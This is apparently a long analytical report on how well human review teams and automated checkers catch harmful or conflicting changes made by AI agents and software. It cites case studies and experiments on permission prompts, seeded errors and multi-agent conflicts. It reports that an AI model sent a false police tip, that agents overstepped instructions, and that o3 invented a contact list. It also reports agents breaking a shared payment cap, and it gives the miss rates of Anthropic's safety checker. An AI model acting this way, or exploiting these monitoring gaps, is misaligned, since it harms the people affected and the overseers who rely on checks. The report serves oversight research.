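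The company had generous budgets and many new projects, which made it unusually favourable for AI tools, so its experience may not carry over to hospitals or armies. Most code changes are also easier to undo than a military strike. Even within the company, it is hard to judge the human reviewers from the stable reversal rate. The automated tools may have caught the errors that people used to catch, most of the changes may have been sound from the start, or the reviewers may have saved their comments for the changes that needed them. Planting known errors in the changes would help distinguish these explanations.

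## Do reviewers catch the wrong changes?

To measure how well reviewers detect harmful changes, a cell needs the share of harmful changes they stop and the share of sound changes they stop by mistake. Neither the software company's reversal rate nor an approval rate measures this.

### Ten harmful changes in a thousand

Suppose 1,000 changes reach a cell and 10 of them are harmful. The reviewers catch 70% of the harmful changes and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones.

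| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| **Sound** | About 50 | About 940 | 990 |
| **Total** | About 57 | About 943 | 1,000 |

Only one in eight flagged changes is harmful, although the reviewers judge both harmful and sound changes fairly well. Sound changes are so much more common that wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more flags than catching most of the harmful ones. The review is still useful, because it cuts harmful changes from 1% of those submitted to about 0.3% of those that take effect. But a manager who counted correct decisions would rate these reviewers, with about 948 right out of 1,000, below someone who approved everything unread and got 990 right.

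False flags take time to investigate and delay good work, so reviewers have a reason to flag less. Suppose they start to flag only 1% of sound changes and 50% of harmful ones. They now raise about 40 fewer false flags but miss two more harmful changes. This is worthwhile only if a missed harmful change does less damage than 20 false flags, which may be true of a wrong product photo but not of deleted patient records. Unless the cell decides how to weigh missed harmful changes against false flags, each reviewer will decide individually.

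### Why people miss rare errors

Automation bias can make a reviewer follow bad advice despite evidence against it, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related effect called anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. They also cite research in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style as a sign of accuracy. An approval screen that opens with a neatly worded proposal encourages both mistakes.

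Attention also fades the longer someone keeps watch. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth. In the 1940s, he had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in equal steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in the half hours that followed.

The rarity of bad changes matters at an approval gate too. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. People who almost always answer "nothing there" stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they answer anything else. They also raise fewer false alarms, so rarity pushes them towards the trade-off described above, whether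 or not it is a good one.

Expertise doesn't remove the effect. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. They knew the later session was a test, which may have sharpened their attention. A cell whose reviewers do well in a training exercise full of errors should expect them to do worse in routine work, where errors are rare.

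### Experiments on people and AI advice

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

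The average combines two opposite effects, and the difference matters for a cell. The combination tended to beat both people and AI alone where people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to lower the result where the AI was better. Someone who knows the work better than the AI can presumably also tell when to ignore it. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, so there are probably now more tasks where adding human reviewers lowers the result.

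Most of these experiments measured average accuracy, which isn't quite what a cell is for. A reviewer who makes a few good decisions worse but stops one disaster may lower the average and still be worth employing. Participants also typically had no colleague to ask or second source to check.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination by AI. About 1,400 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some had a system that discriminated, and others had one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their own prejudices also affected their choices. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put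 their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the system.

One likely reason for the result is that discrimination rarely shows in a single case. A rejection may look reasonable until someone compares it with a hundred others. Even conscientious reviewers could miss the pattern if they see one recommendation at a time, so a cell that has to catch this kind of error needs aggregate figures as well as individual files.

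### People supervising AI agents

More recent evidence comes from coding agents, which may ask permission before they run a command. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering article about the company's coding agent. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which is more informative. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to read, though people may also reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they have found a danger.

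Many users have stopped answering the requests. Half of the command-line version's users have written a rule that automatically approves some commands, and nearly all of these rules are broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the request did not tell the user what would happen. A request to run a script called "setup.py", for instance, looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Because the study covers only failures, it can't show how often review works, but it does distinguish users who didn't review an action from those who did but couldn't have known what it would do.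 *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise recommends that permission requests make an action's consequences and reversibility clearer, and warns against treating repeated approval as a preference.

Anthropic also ran what amounts to a seeded-error test. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

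Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most requests with the checker, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own code was at risk. Anthropic also doesn't report how often they refused safe commands. Even so, 13.6% is so low that testers in a more realistic setting would have to do several times better to be a dependable safeguard.

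Testers caught few commands that the checker missed. The checker blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the checker allowed. It follows that 137 were caught by both and 110 by neither. Putting the testers behind the checker would have raised the share caught from 89% to 89.6%. Testers also did worse on the commands the checker missed, refusing only 5% of them compared with 15% of those it blocked.

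In the engineering article, Anthropic found that the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says the checker is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

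People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 60% of the unnecessary actions and wrongly refused 6% of the necessary ones. These rates are close to those in the worked example. If 10 of 1,000 changes were harmful, reviewers with these rates would catch six and wrongly flag about 58 others.

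That projection is probably too optimistic, because participants in Yan's study should have refused 39% of the agent's actions, and rare errors are harder to catch. On the other hand, some of the seven actions they should have refused were hardly harmful. Almost 90% of these participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68% of the actions they should have refused.

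Yan also tested two ways of asking people for approval less often. In one group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent ten to the participants, including all seven unwanted ones. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each request instead of 8, yet blocked only 54% of the unwanted actions. In another group, participants first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions.

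This counts against the argument that fewer decisions make better ones, but doesn't refute it. Participants spent only about two minutes making decisions, so nobody had time to tire, and Yan added people to the rule-writing group after the original random assignment. Still, the study suggests that a shorter queue won't improve detection by itself if reviewers lack a reason to say no. All three groups felt about equally in control, so a cell shouldn't treat its reviewers' confidence as evidence that they are catching errors.

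### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million worth of shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, creating an order for $444 billion. Two years later, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the firm a combined £61.6 million, and their notices describe minute by minute how its checks worked. No AI was involved, and a person made the error while the software warned about it, but the case shows how a large volume of warnings affects a reviewer.

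According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a single pop-up window listed 711 warnings and displayed the first 18. Reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that 65 were hard blocks, which the trader could not override, and the rest were soft warnings, which the trader dismissed with one click. A second window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

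The display had also falsely reassured the trader. A data feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by minus one instead of by their price. The trader checked the result, saw 58 million with a minus sign in front, and took it for the intended sale. The warning meant to show the value of the whole order could show only that market data was missing.

Two teams that monitored trading in real time also failed. One was covering for absent colleagues and did not react to 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. Fixed limits and automatic suspensions held back about 94% of the $444 billion. The firm still sold $1.4 billion of shares, European markets fell sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

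The trader who had dismissed hundreds of warnings also caught the error. Eleven minutes after sending the order, the trader opened a separate risk display, expecting a positive position of about $1.1 billion, and found a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader needed only this one number to see that something was wrong. It came from a different system, and the trader knew what it should be.

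### School buses in Austin

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. On 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for one. The car then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was loading children. It hit nobody. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

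The car was right to be cautious, and the human answer overrode that caution. The report doesn't establish what the assistant could see, how long the answer took or why it was wrong. Several human drivers had already passed the bus, which may have led the assistant to think its signals were off, but this is a guess. This is also only one documented answer, and Waymo has not published how often its staff answer such questions correctly.

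Most of the earlier violations had another cause. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, traces them to software released that August. Cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it and moved off. Waymo finished installing a correction in November 2025. A year later the regulator opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles, and Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after that correction. Remote staff are not to blame for all of these violations. The option of asking a person did not make up for the software's fault, because a car doesn't request help when its software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision.

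Austin ISD's bus drivers had not reported Waymo cars illegally passing their buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's police found the violations when they went back through video from the district's own bus cameras, after a similar incident in Atlanta made the news.

### Two months to find a police tip

When no one reviews an AI's actions before they take effect, detection depends on someone reading the records afterwards. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The company took about two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called unacceptable. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, along with other unintended actions by its models on real websites, and described the overall impact as minimal.

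The tip was marked as spam, so it caused less trouble for its recipients than for its sender. A log can contain complete evidence of a harmful action but protect nobody until someone searches it for the right thing. Cells that let some changes through without review should therefore measure whether they notice the bad ones and how long it takes.

### What software teams report about change boards

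DORA, a research programme now part of Google, has spent more than a decade surveying people who build and run software. In its 2019 report, teams that needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, meaning that they released changes slowly, recovered slowly from failures or had more of them. The researchers found no evidence that more formal outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, who led the early surveys, had already concluded in *Accelerate* (2018) that approval by an outside body was worse than no approval process. They recommended review by colleagues on the same team, backed by automated tests.

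Because this is a survey, it can't establish that boards cause poor performance. A company with fragile systems and a history of failures is more likely to set up a board. Still, if boards caught many faulty changes, there should be some sign of it in the failure rates. A plausible explanation is that board members read a summary of a change they did not write, in a system they do not run, with a dozen other changes on the agenda.

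In DORA's 2023 survey, teams with faster code reviews had 50% higher delivery performance, which is some evidence against the idea that slower reviews are more careful. The 2024 survey estimated that a 25% increase in AI use was associated with a 7.2% drop in release stability. In 2025, AI use was associated with faster delivery but still with lower stability. These figures don't show whether an outside board would have caught the extra failures. They do weaken the assumption that existing review practices can handle AI-written changes without trouble, although the company He and colleagues studied saw no rise in reversals.

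### When reviewers do catch the error

People have caught machine errors in demanding conditions. The best-studied case is that of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, who overrode many of their algorithm's mistakes. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that a technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overruling a score required a supervisor's approval. They also considered information from case records and from the phone call that reported the family.

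The Citigroup trader and the Austin school police each had a source of information that the original error had not affected. Anthropic's testers had only the text of the command, which the automatic checker could also read and interpreted better. Independent information explains the difference between these cases more convincingly than effort or seniority does, since the trader was equally professional when responding to the pop-up and when reading the risk display.

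Having more time and fewer cases probably helps reviewers, though the evidence is less direct. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, and plans are rarer. But when a model removed some requests from the queue, Yan's participants had 50% more time for each remaining request and did not block more. Extra time helps little unless reviewers can do more than reread the same screen, such as make a phone call or check a second record.

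Some errors show up only in aggregate data. In October 2025, a few weeks after the software was widely released, Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus fault by analysing why the company's cars were passing buses more often. A cell with access to such figures can stop a whole class of changes, even if nobody could have identified the first bad one.

### Testing a cell with planted errors

Airport security has long used planted errors. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray picture of an ordinary bag, and tells the screener afterwards whether they caught it. A cell could do the same with changes:

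1. Someone outside the cell writes seeded errors, preferably modelled on real failures. Some should require information that isn't on the reviewer's screen.
2. Software mixes them at random into the ordinary queue, in the usual format, and makes sure that an approved one can't take effect. Anthropic changed only the text that its testers saw.
3. The log records each answer, the time it took, how far into the shift it came and how many changes were waiting.
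4. The reviewer learns the result, and the software removes the error.
5. The cell counts false flags on ordinary changes over the same period. Without this step, a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

The precision of a measured detection rate depends on the number of seeded errors. A cell needs about 80 to measure a rate of around 70% to within ten percentage points. If it reviews 200 changes a day and seeds an error in one of every 50, it will reach 80 in 20 working days. At one in 500, it would need 200 working days.

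The mammogram study suggests that the faster schedule may inflate the score. Reviewers will probably catch a larger share of errors planted in one of every 50 changes than of real errors that occur in one of every 500, because errors at the higher rate are no longer very rare. A cell that plants errors only during an annual audit will therefore overestimate how well its reviewers do the rest of the year. If it plants them all year, its reviewers may actually perform as well as the score indicates, because they encounter errors regularly.

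Seeded errors are also limited to the kinds their writer can think of. Another method has two reviewers look for real errors separately. If one finds 14, the other finds 12, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 14 × 12 ÷ 8, or 21. Together they have found 18, so about three remain.

This estimate works only if the two reviewers don't tend to miss the same things. We can check it against Anthropic's results, because the true total is known. Testers caught 143 commands, the checker caught 937, and 137 were caught by both. From these counts, the formula gives a total of 978, which would leave 35 undetected, but both had missed 110. The formula will underestimate the number missed whenever two reviewers, whether people or programs, share a blind spot.

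The most useful measure of a cell that already has automatic checks is the share of errors missed by the software that its people catch. Anthropic's testers caught 6 out of 116, but they didn't know the code and worked alone. If a trained cell did no better after six months at full volume, its approval gate would be adding delay but little protection. If it caught half, with few enough false flags to investigate each one, it would halve the harm that gets through, and the sceptics would be wrong about that cell. Results will probably vary by type of error, with people doing poorly on a dangerous command that the software has already checked and much better on something like the warehouse fire exit, which appeared in no program's records.

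## Can a cell see conflicts between changes?

The warehouse's two aisle closures blocked the way to the fire exit only in combination, so a reviewer who checked either one alone would have found no fault. To catch a conflict, a person or program needs to see both changes and know what connects them.

### Pairs grow faster than changes

If *n* changes are in progress at once, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict, so 10 changes make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. If a company doubles both its changes and its reviewers, each reviewer still reads the same number of changes, but the number of pairs per reviewer roughly doubles.

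Dividing the work also means that, for most pairs of changes, no single reviewer sees both. If ten reviewers take ten of the 100 changes each, each reviewer can compare 45 pairs, which makes 450 in all. In the other 4,500 pairs, or 91% of all pairs, the two changes go to different reviewers. This strengthens the case for a separate conflict seat like the planner controller's.

The person in that seat could not compare every pair either, because 4,950 pairs at ten seconds each would take almost 14 hours. Most pairs, however, consist of unrelated changes, and software can discard any pair whose changes don't affect the same thing. If each of the 100 changes affects three of a company's 300 systems, chosen at random, only about 150 pairs have a system in common. One person spending a minute on each could examine them in two and a half hours. But this check depends on complete records. It would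 have discarded the pair of aisle closures, because no record linked either aisle to the fire exit.

Comparing pairs also fails when a limit applies to a total. Three credits of $15 to one customer break a $40 limit, although any two stay under it. A hundred changes make 161,700 groups of three, which is too many to search. A running total reveals the problem with one addition per change.

### Four kinds of conflict

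The easiest conflicts to define are two claims on one resource, such as a room, a runway or a file. The best figures come from coding agents. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) took one pair of code changes that agents had open at the same time from each of 716 projects, and tried to merge each pair. When both changes came from the same brand of agent, 19.8% of the pairs clashed, compared with 41.7% when the brands differed. Of 2,807 projects, only 122 had overlapping changes from different brands, and those projects may be unusual in other ways, so mixing brands may not have caused the higher rate.

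In about 27% of the conflicting files, one agent had edited a file that the other had deleted. The merging software flags such clashes, but it misses others. If one change makes a function require an extra input and another calls the function in its old form, the two merge cleanly, and the fault appears only when someone builds the program. Other pairs merge, build and then give wrong results. For example, one change might start storing prices in cents while another adds a fee of "5", meaning five dollars. Xu and colleagues counted only the clashes that the merging software finds, so the full rate is higher.

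*AgenticFlict* (2026), a dataset by Ogenrwot and Businge, records conflicts between agents' changes and the main version of each project. Most are small but a few are very large, so a cell that plans staffing from the number of conflicts could badly underestimate the work.

Changes can also conflict when two records describe the same person or thing. For example, a customer may appear in a shop's database under both a maiden name and a married name. One agent may close the first account while another sends a replacement card for the second. Each agent's action is consistent with the record it used.

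Two teams can also understand the same situation differently. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built simulated companies staffed by AI agents and ran them with ten models. In one run, a finance manager personally favoured an 18% discount that the pricing committee had not approved. A summary didn't mention that the committee had yet to decide, the customer database then listed the request as reviewed, and the final email told the customer that the discount was approved. Across 150 runs, 38 final emails were wrong about whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

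Finally, some changes interact only over time. In another of these simulated companies, five service agents could each pay compensation to the same customer. Each agent had its own approval limit, and a shared cap applied to the total. The agents broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs, and each of the ten models did so at least once. The agents could look up earlier payments but did so less often when the company put more pressure on them to perform. A reviewer who checked each payment only against the agent's own limit would have found nothing wrong.

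### Track 4474

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing 290 people. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack them. The ship's Aegis combat system collected radar data, gave each aircraft a track number and exchanged tracks with other ships. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, an account by the director of the US Navy's historical command, describes how the track numbers became confused:

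1. The airliner took off 27 minutes late from an airport that fighters also used. An operator on Vincennes picked up a military identification signal, most likely from an F-14 on the ground, and attached it to the airliner.
2. Vincennes was tracking the airliner as number 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, had it as number 4131.
3. The Aegis computer matched the two tracks, and the airliner became 4131.
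4. The computer gave the number 4474 to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman, which was descending towards its aircraft carrier.
5. Captain William Rogers, who commanded Vincennes, asked for an update on 4474. The reply was "TN 4474 is descending, speed 450 knots", which was true of the Navy jet.
6. The airliner was still climbing, and the ship's own radar showed this under 4131. Rogers gave the order to fire when it was about ten miles away.

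The computer correctly merged the two tracks, because both represented the same aircraft. The danger came from giving the old track number to another aircraft while people were still using it for the first.

The Navy's inquiry established that the altitude report was false, but not why it was made. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the false report the most puzzling mistake of all in an endorsement printed with the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The sensor data was accurate, and the captain received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then one member of the team began to report that it was descending. Three others supported him, although it isn't clear that they had concluded this independently. Crowe wrote that the inquiry could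 not satisfactorily reconcile their belief with the recorded data.

Cox's explanation, that the report described the wrong aircraft, therefore goes further than Crowe's. It is a good inference because it explains how accurate data could have produced a false report. But the team member may simply have misread a correct figure. He reported falling altitude more than once in less than half a minute, during a gun battle with Iranian boats. The error's effect is also uncertain. Crowe thought it unlikely that this one report settled the captain's decision, since an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was still approaching and not answering warnings.

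The error persisted after the battle. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe himself told the public that the aircraft had been diving, but the inquiry later found that it had been climbing.

Crowe recommended that a senior member of the team confirm reports as important as a change in altitude, and suggested looking at ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's main display. A second check would help only if it started from the aircraft's position, because someone who also looked up 4474 could have confirmed the mistake. A cell that oversees AI agents can prevent this kind of error more directly by never reusing a number while anyone might still use it for the old item. When two records merge, looking up the old number should lead to the merged record.

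The two ships also had different assessments of the same aircraft, track 4131. Commander David Carlson of USS Sides knew that Vincennes had labelled it an F-14, but he saw that it was climbing steadily, sent out no signals typical of an F-14 and did not react when he aimed his missile radar at it. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* recounts that, to Carlson, it had not behaved like a combat aircraft. He concluded that it was a civilian airliner but did not pass on his view, because he assumed that Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had better information.

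The network gave both ships the same track number for the airliner but did not show that their captains disagreed about what it was. Software could detect such a disagreement if each team had to record its own judgement. If everyone in a cell had to fill in a field for "what do you think this is?", a junior reviewer would not have to decide whether to contradict a better-equipped colleague.

### Redrawing sectors over Europe

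Air traffic planners face this problem too, and almost every change they make affects neighbouring airspace. A control centre divides its airspace into sectors, each with its own controllers, and splits or merges them as traffic rises and falls. These sectors are separate from the military training areas that airspace management cells allocate. SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, has been developing dynamic airspace configuration, in which software helps find sector layouts that suit the expected traffic.

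In an invented example, 50 flights are due to enter a sector in one hour, and its limit is 40. One planner splits the sector in two and frees a controller for the new half by merging two quiet neighbouring sectors, which expect 17 and 18 flights. Another planner reroutes 12 of the 50 flights through the first of those neighbours. Either plan would work alone, but together they put 47 flights into the merged sector, which also has a limit of 40. The detour is also unnecessary, because the split has already dealt with the overload.

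The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ.09-W2-44 SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V3* (2023) describes a project whose main aim is to plan sector layouts and traffic measures together rather than in two separate steps. Planning tools search for a suitable layout based on the complexity of the expected traffic, controllers' workload and the number of controllers available. A local traffic manager works closely with a second planner, who links traffic management with the control room. Both use the same information from roughly six hours to 15 minutes before an expected overload.

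In the operating method the SESAR Joint Undertaking describes, software detects likely overloads, helps analyse them and monitors the measures in force. A "what-if" service lets planners test a measure before they apply it. People select the measure, and the project defines their responsibilities separately for three periods: six to two hours ahead, two hours to 40 minutes, and 40 to 15 minutes. It also allows two chains of command. Either the European network manager leads the planning and passes more responsibility to local staff as the time approaches, or local staff lead from the start while the network manager monitors and mediates.

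The project's safety analysts identified hazards including a poor layout that planners can't fully correct by managing the traffic, and a traffic measure that staff only partly carry out. A cell could create the same kind of problem by editing one of two linked changes, so it should check the final combination as well as the original proposals.

Sector planning suits software because each sector has a limit and each flight has a forecast position, so a program can add up the effects of several changes before anyone makes them. Few companies know this much about what their AI agents are about to do.

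### Reasoning scattered across agents

The link between two agents' changes may exist only in messages that nobody reads. Reid and colleagues point out that even if each agent's log is complete and readable, the reasons for a decision may be spread over several agents and handoffs, so that no single log contains them all. Some harm also results from many actions that were each reasonable, with no decisive step.

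One example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list for an event. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The request and the empty file were each harmless on their own, and only someone who asked where the file had come from could see the mistake.

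Reid and colleagues recommend a readable handoff record that lists the objective, the sending and receiving agents, the delegated task and the relevant context. They also suggest an interaction graph (a map of how information moves between agents) and tools to search and summarise the logs. To test these aids, an organisation would give reviewers a sample of completed jobs and ask them to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence and where someone could have intervened. It would then measure the reviewers' accuracy, speed and confidence, and record which handoffs they missed.

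### Tests of the proposed aids

Readable summaries have the best evidence from human users. In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 12 developers to diagnose failed runs of a multi-agent system, giving them 20 minutes per run. Each developer worked on one run with plain logs and another with summaries at three levels: the overall plan, the actions within it and the individual operations. The developers found an average of 3.67 failures with the summaries and 2.25 without. The summaries helped most with bad plans and skipped steps, which are hard to recognise when reading one log entry at a time.

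The developers also agreed more when they had summaries. Of the failures found in a run, 58% were identified by all three people who examined it with summaries, compared with 20% with plain logs. This agreement matters because there was no answer key, so some of the extra "failures" could have been mistakes. However, the developers knew that something had gone wrong, and a reviewer with four minutes for a change that is probably sound may not look as hard. Nobody in the study had to decide whether two live changes could both go ahead.

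The evidence for workflow maps is weaker. *XAgen* (2025) is a tool that displays a multi-agent job as a flowchart. Eight people from its developers' own organisation tried it and reported that the flowchart made the job easier to follow. They gave their lowest ratings to the feature that let them send feedback to the agents, so it may be easier to help people understand a job than to help them correct it.

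Ma and colleagues tested an interaction graph with an AI auditor instead of people. Of the 100 records the auditor examined, 44 contained a known interaction failure. The auditor found all 44 even without the graph, so the graph could not have improved detection, but it reduced the amount of text the auditor had to process by 21.9%. Their test of the auditor's reports may be more useful to a human reviewer. When the auditor had to cite the steps behind each finding in a fixed format, 80 of its 81 findings led to real steps in the record, compared with 42 of 87 when it was given a free-text request. A reviewer can check a suspected conflict much faster by opening the two cited steps than by rereading the job.

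*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) finds that a firm restriction can weaken or disappear as agents pass work along, even when the handoff keeps its fixed format. For instance, a summary may turn an order to stop into a caveat, or a required approval into an optional check. A cell should therefore copy restrictions word for word instead of letting each agent restate them. Programs can then check the result against the original. In a test reported in *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), fixed rules caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a stated requirement, while an AI checker caught 59.0%.

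### Which conflicts to give to software

Software should look for any conflict that an organisation can express as a rule, such as two bookings for one room, edits to the same file, a total above a cap, or an email that announces an approval with no matching decision on record. People make these comparisons slowly, and there are soon too many pairs for any cell to check. After Ma and colleagues had AI agents repair the compensation workflow, the total stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs. They tested the repair with only one model, but a control on the total doesn't depend on each service agent looking up earlier payments.

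An AI checker can also look for conflicts that fixed rules don't cover, such as two plans that rest on incompatible assumptions. If it finds none, that is weak evidence that none exist, especially if the checker resembles the agents it is checking. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

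People are needed when the records may be wrong. If one system lists a shop as closed and another sends it a delivery, software can report the contradiction, but someone may have to phone the shop. People also have to decide between two legitimate claims. A program can detect that an exam and the painters need the school hall on the same morning, and can suggest another date, but the head teacher is responsible for deciding which one moves.

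A person also has to find any connection that isn't in the records, like the route to the fire exit. The cell should then record it, so that software can stop the next pair of closures even when that person is off duty.

A cell can test how well it detects conflicts by planting pairs of conflicting changes, each of which would pass review alone. In some pairs, the records should show that both changes use the same resource. In others, the link should be one that only experienced staff would know. The two changes should reach different reviewers, hours apart. If the software misses pairs of the first type, its rules or records need repair. If people miss most pairs of the second type, the cell needs staff who spend more time where the work happens. Another dashboard wouldn't help, because it would show only what is already in the records.

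## Are class and role changes approved on current information?

A wrong class or role affects every later decision that relies on it. Suppose a pharmacy's stock program lists a medicine as open-shelf although the law now requires a pharmacist to hand it over. At 40 sales a day, the shop makes 3,600 unlawful sales in 90 days. A reviewer who compares each sale with the stock program finds nothing wrong, because every sale matches the label. Reviewing more sales won't help until someone checks whether the label is still correct.

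A label can go wrong in three ways, and an approval gate deals with only one of them:

| Failure | In the pharmacy | What happens at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong change | A manager approves moving the wrong medicine to the open shelf | A reviewer sees the proposal and can stop it |
| Missing change | The law changes, but nobody proposes a new label | Nothing arrives |
| Stranded change | The head pharmacist corrects the ordering system, but the tills read a different list | Nothing arrives, and the pharmacist thinks the problem is solved |

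A cell that judges itself by the proposals it handles can have a perfect record while its labels go out of date. Stranded changes are particularly wasteful because someone in the organisation already knows the right answer.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while classes were under way. The prosecutor in Minab counted 156 dead, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026): 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, the bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives at least 157. Earlier figures were higher. A Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer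 (2026) put the toll at 175 or more in March, and Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 of them children. The prosecutor's count is probably the most reliable, since it is later and lists the victims by group.

The New York Times (2026) reported that the school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that its site had once been part of their base. Accounts of when the site was separated from the base range from 2013 to 2017. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, describes a 2018 satellite image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also appeared on Google Maps and had its own website. Reuters found that its online presence went back years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian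 girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

American databases still listed the site as military. Most reports say they listed it as a Revolutionary Guards facility, but according to Newser, people familiar with the operation said the building was categorized as a "factory", possibly through confusion with a nearby arms depot.

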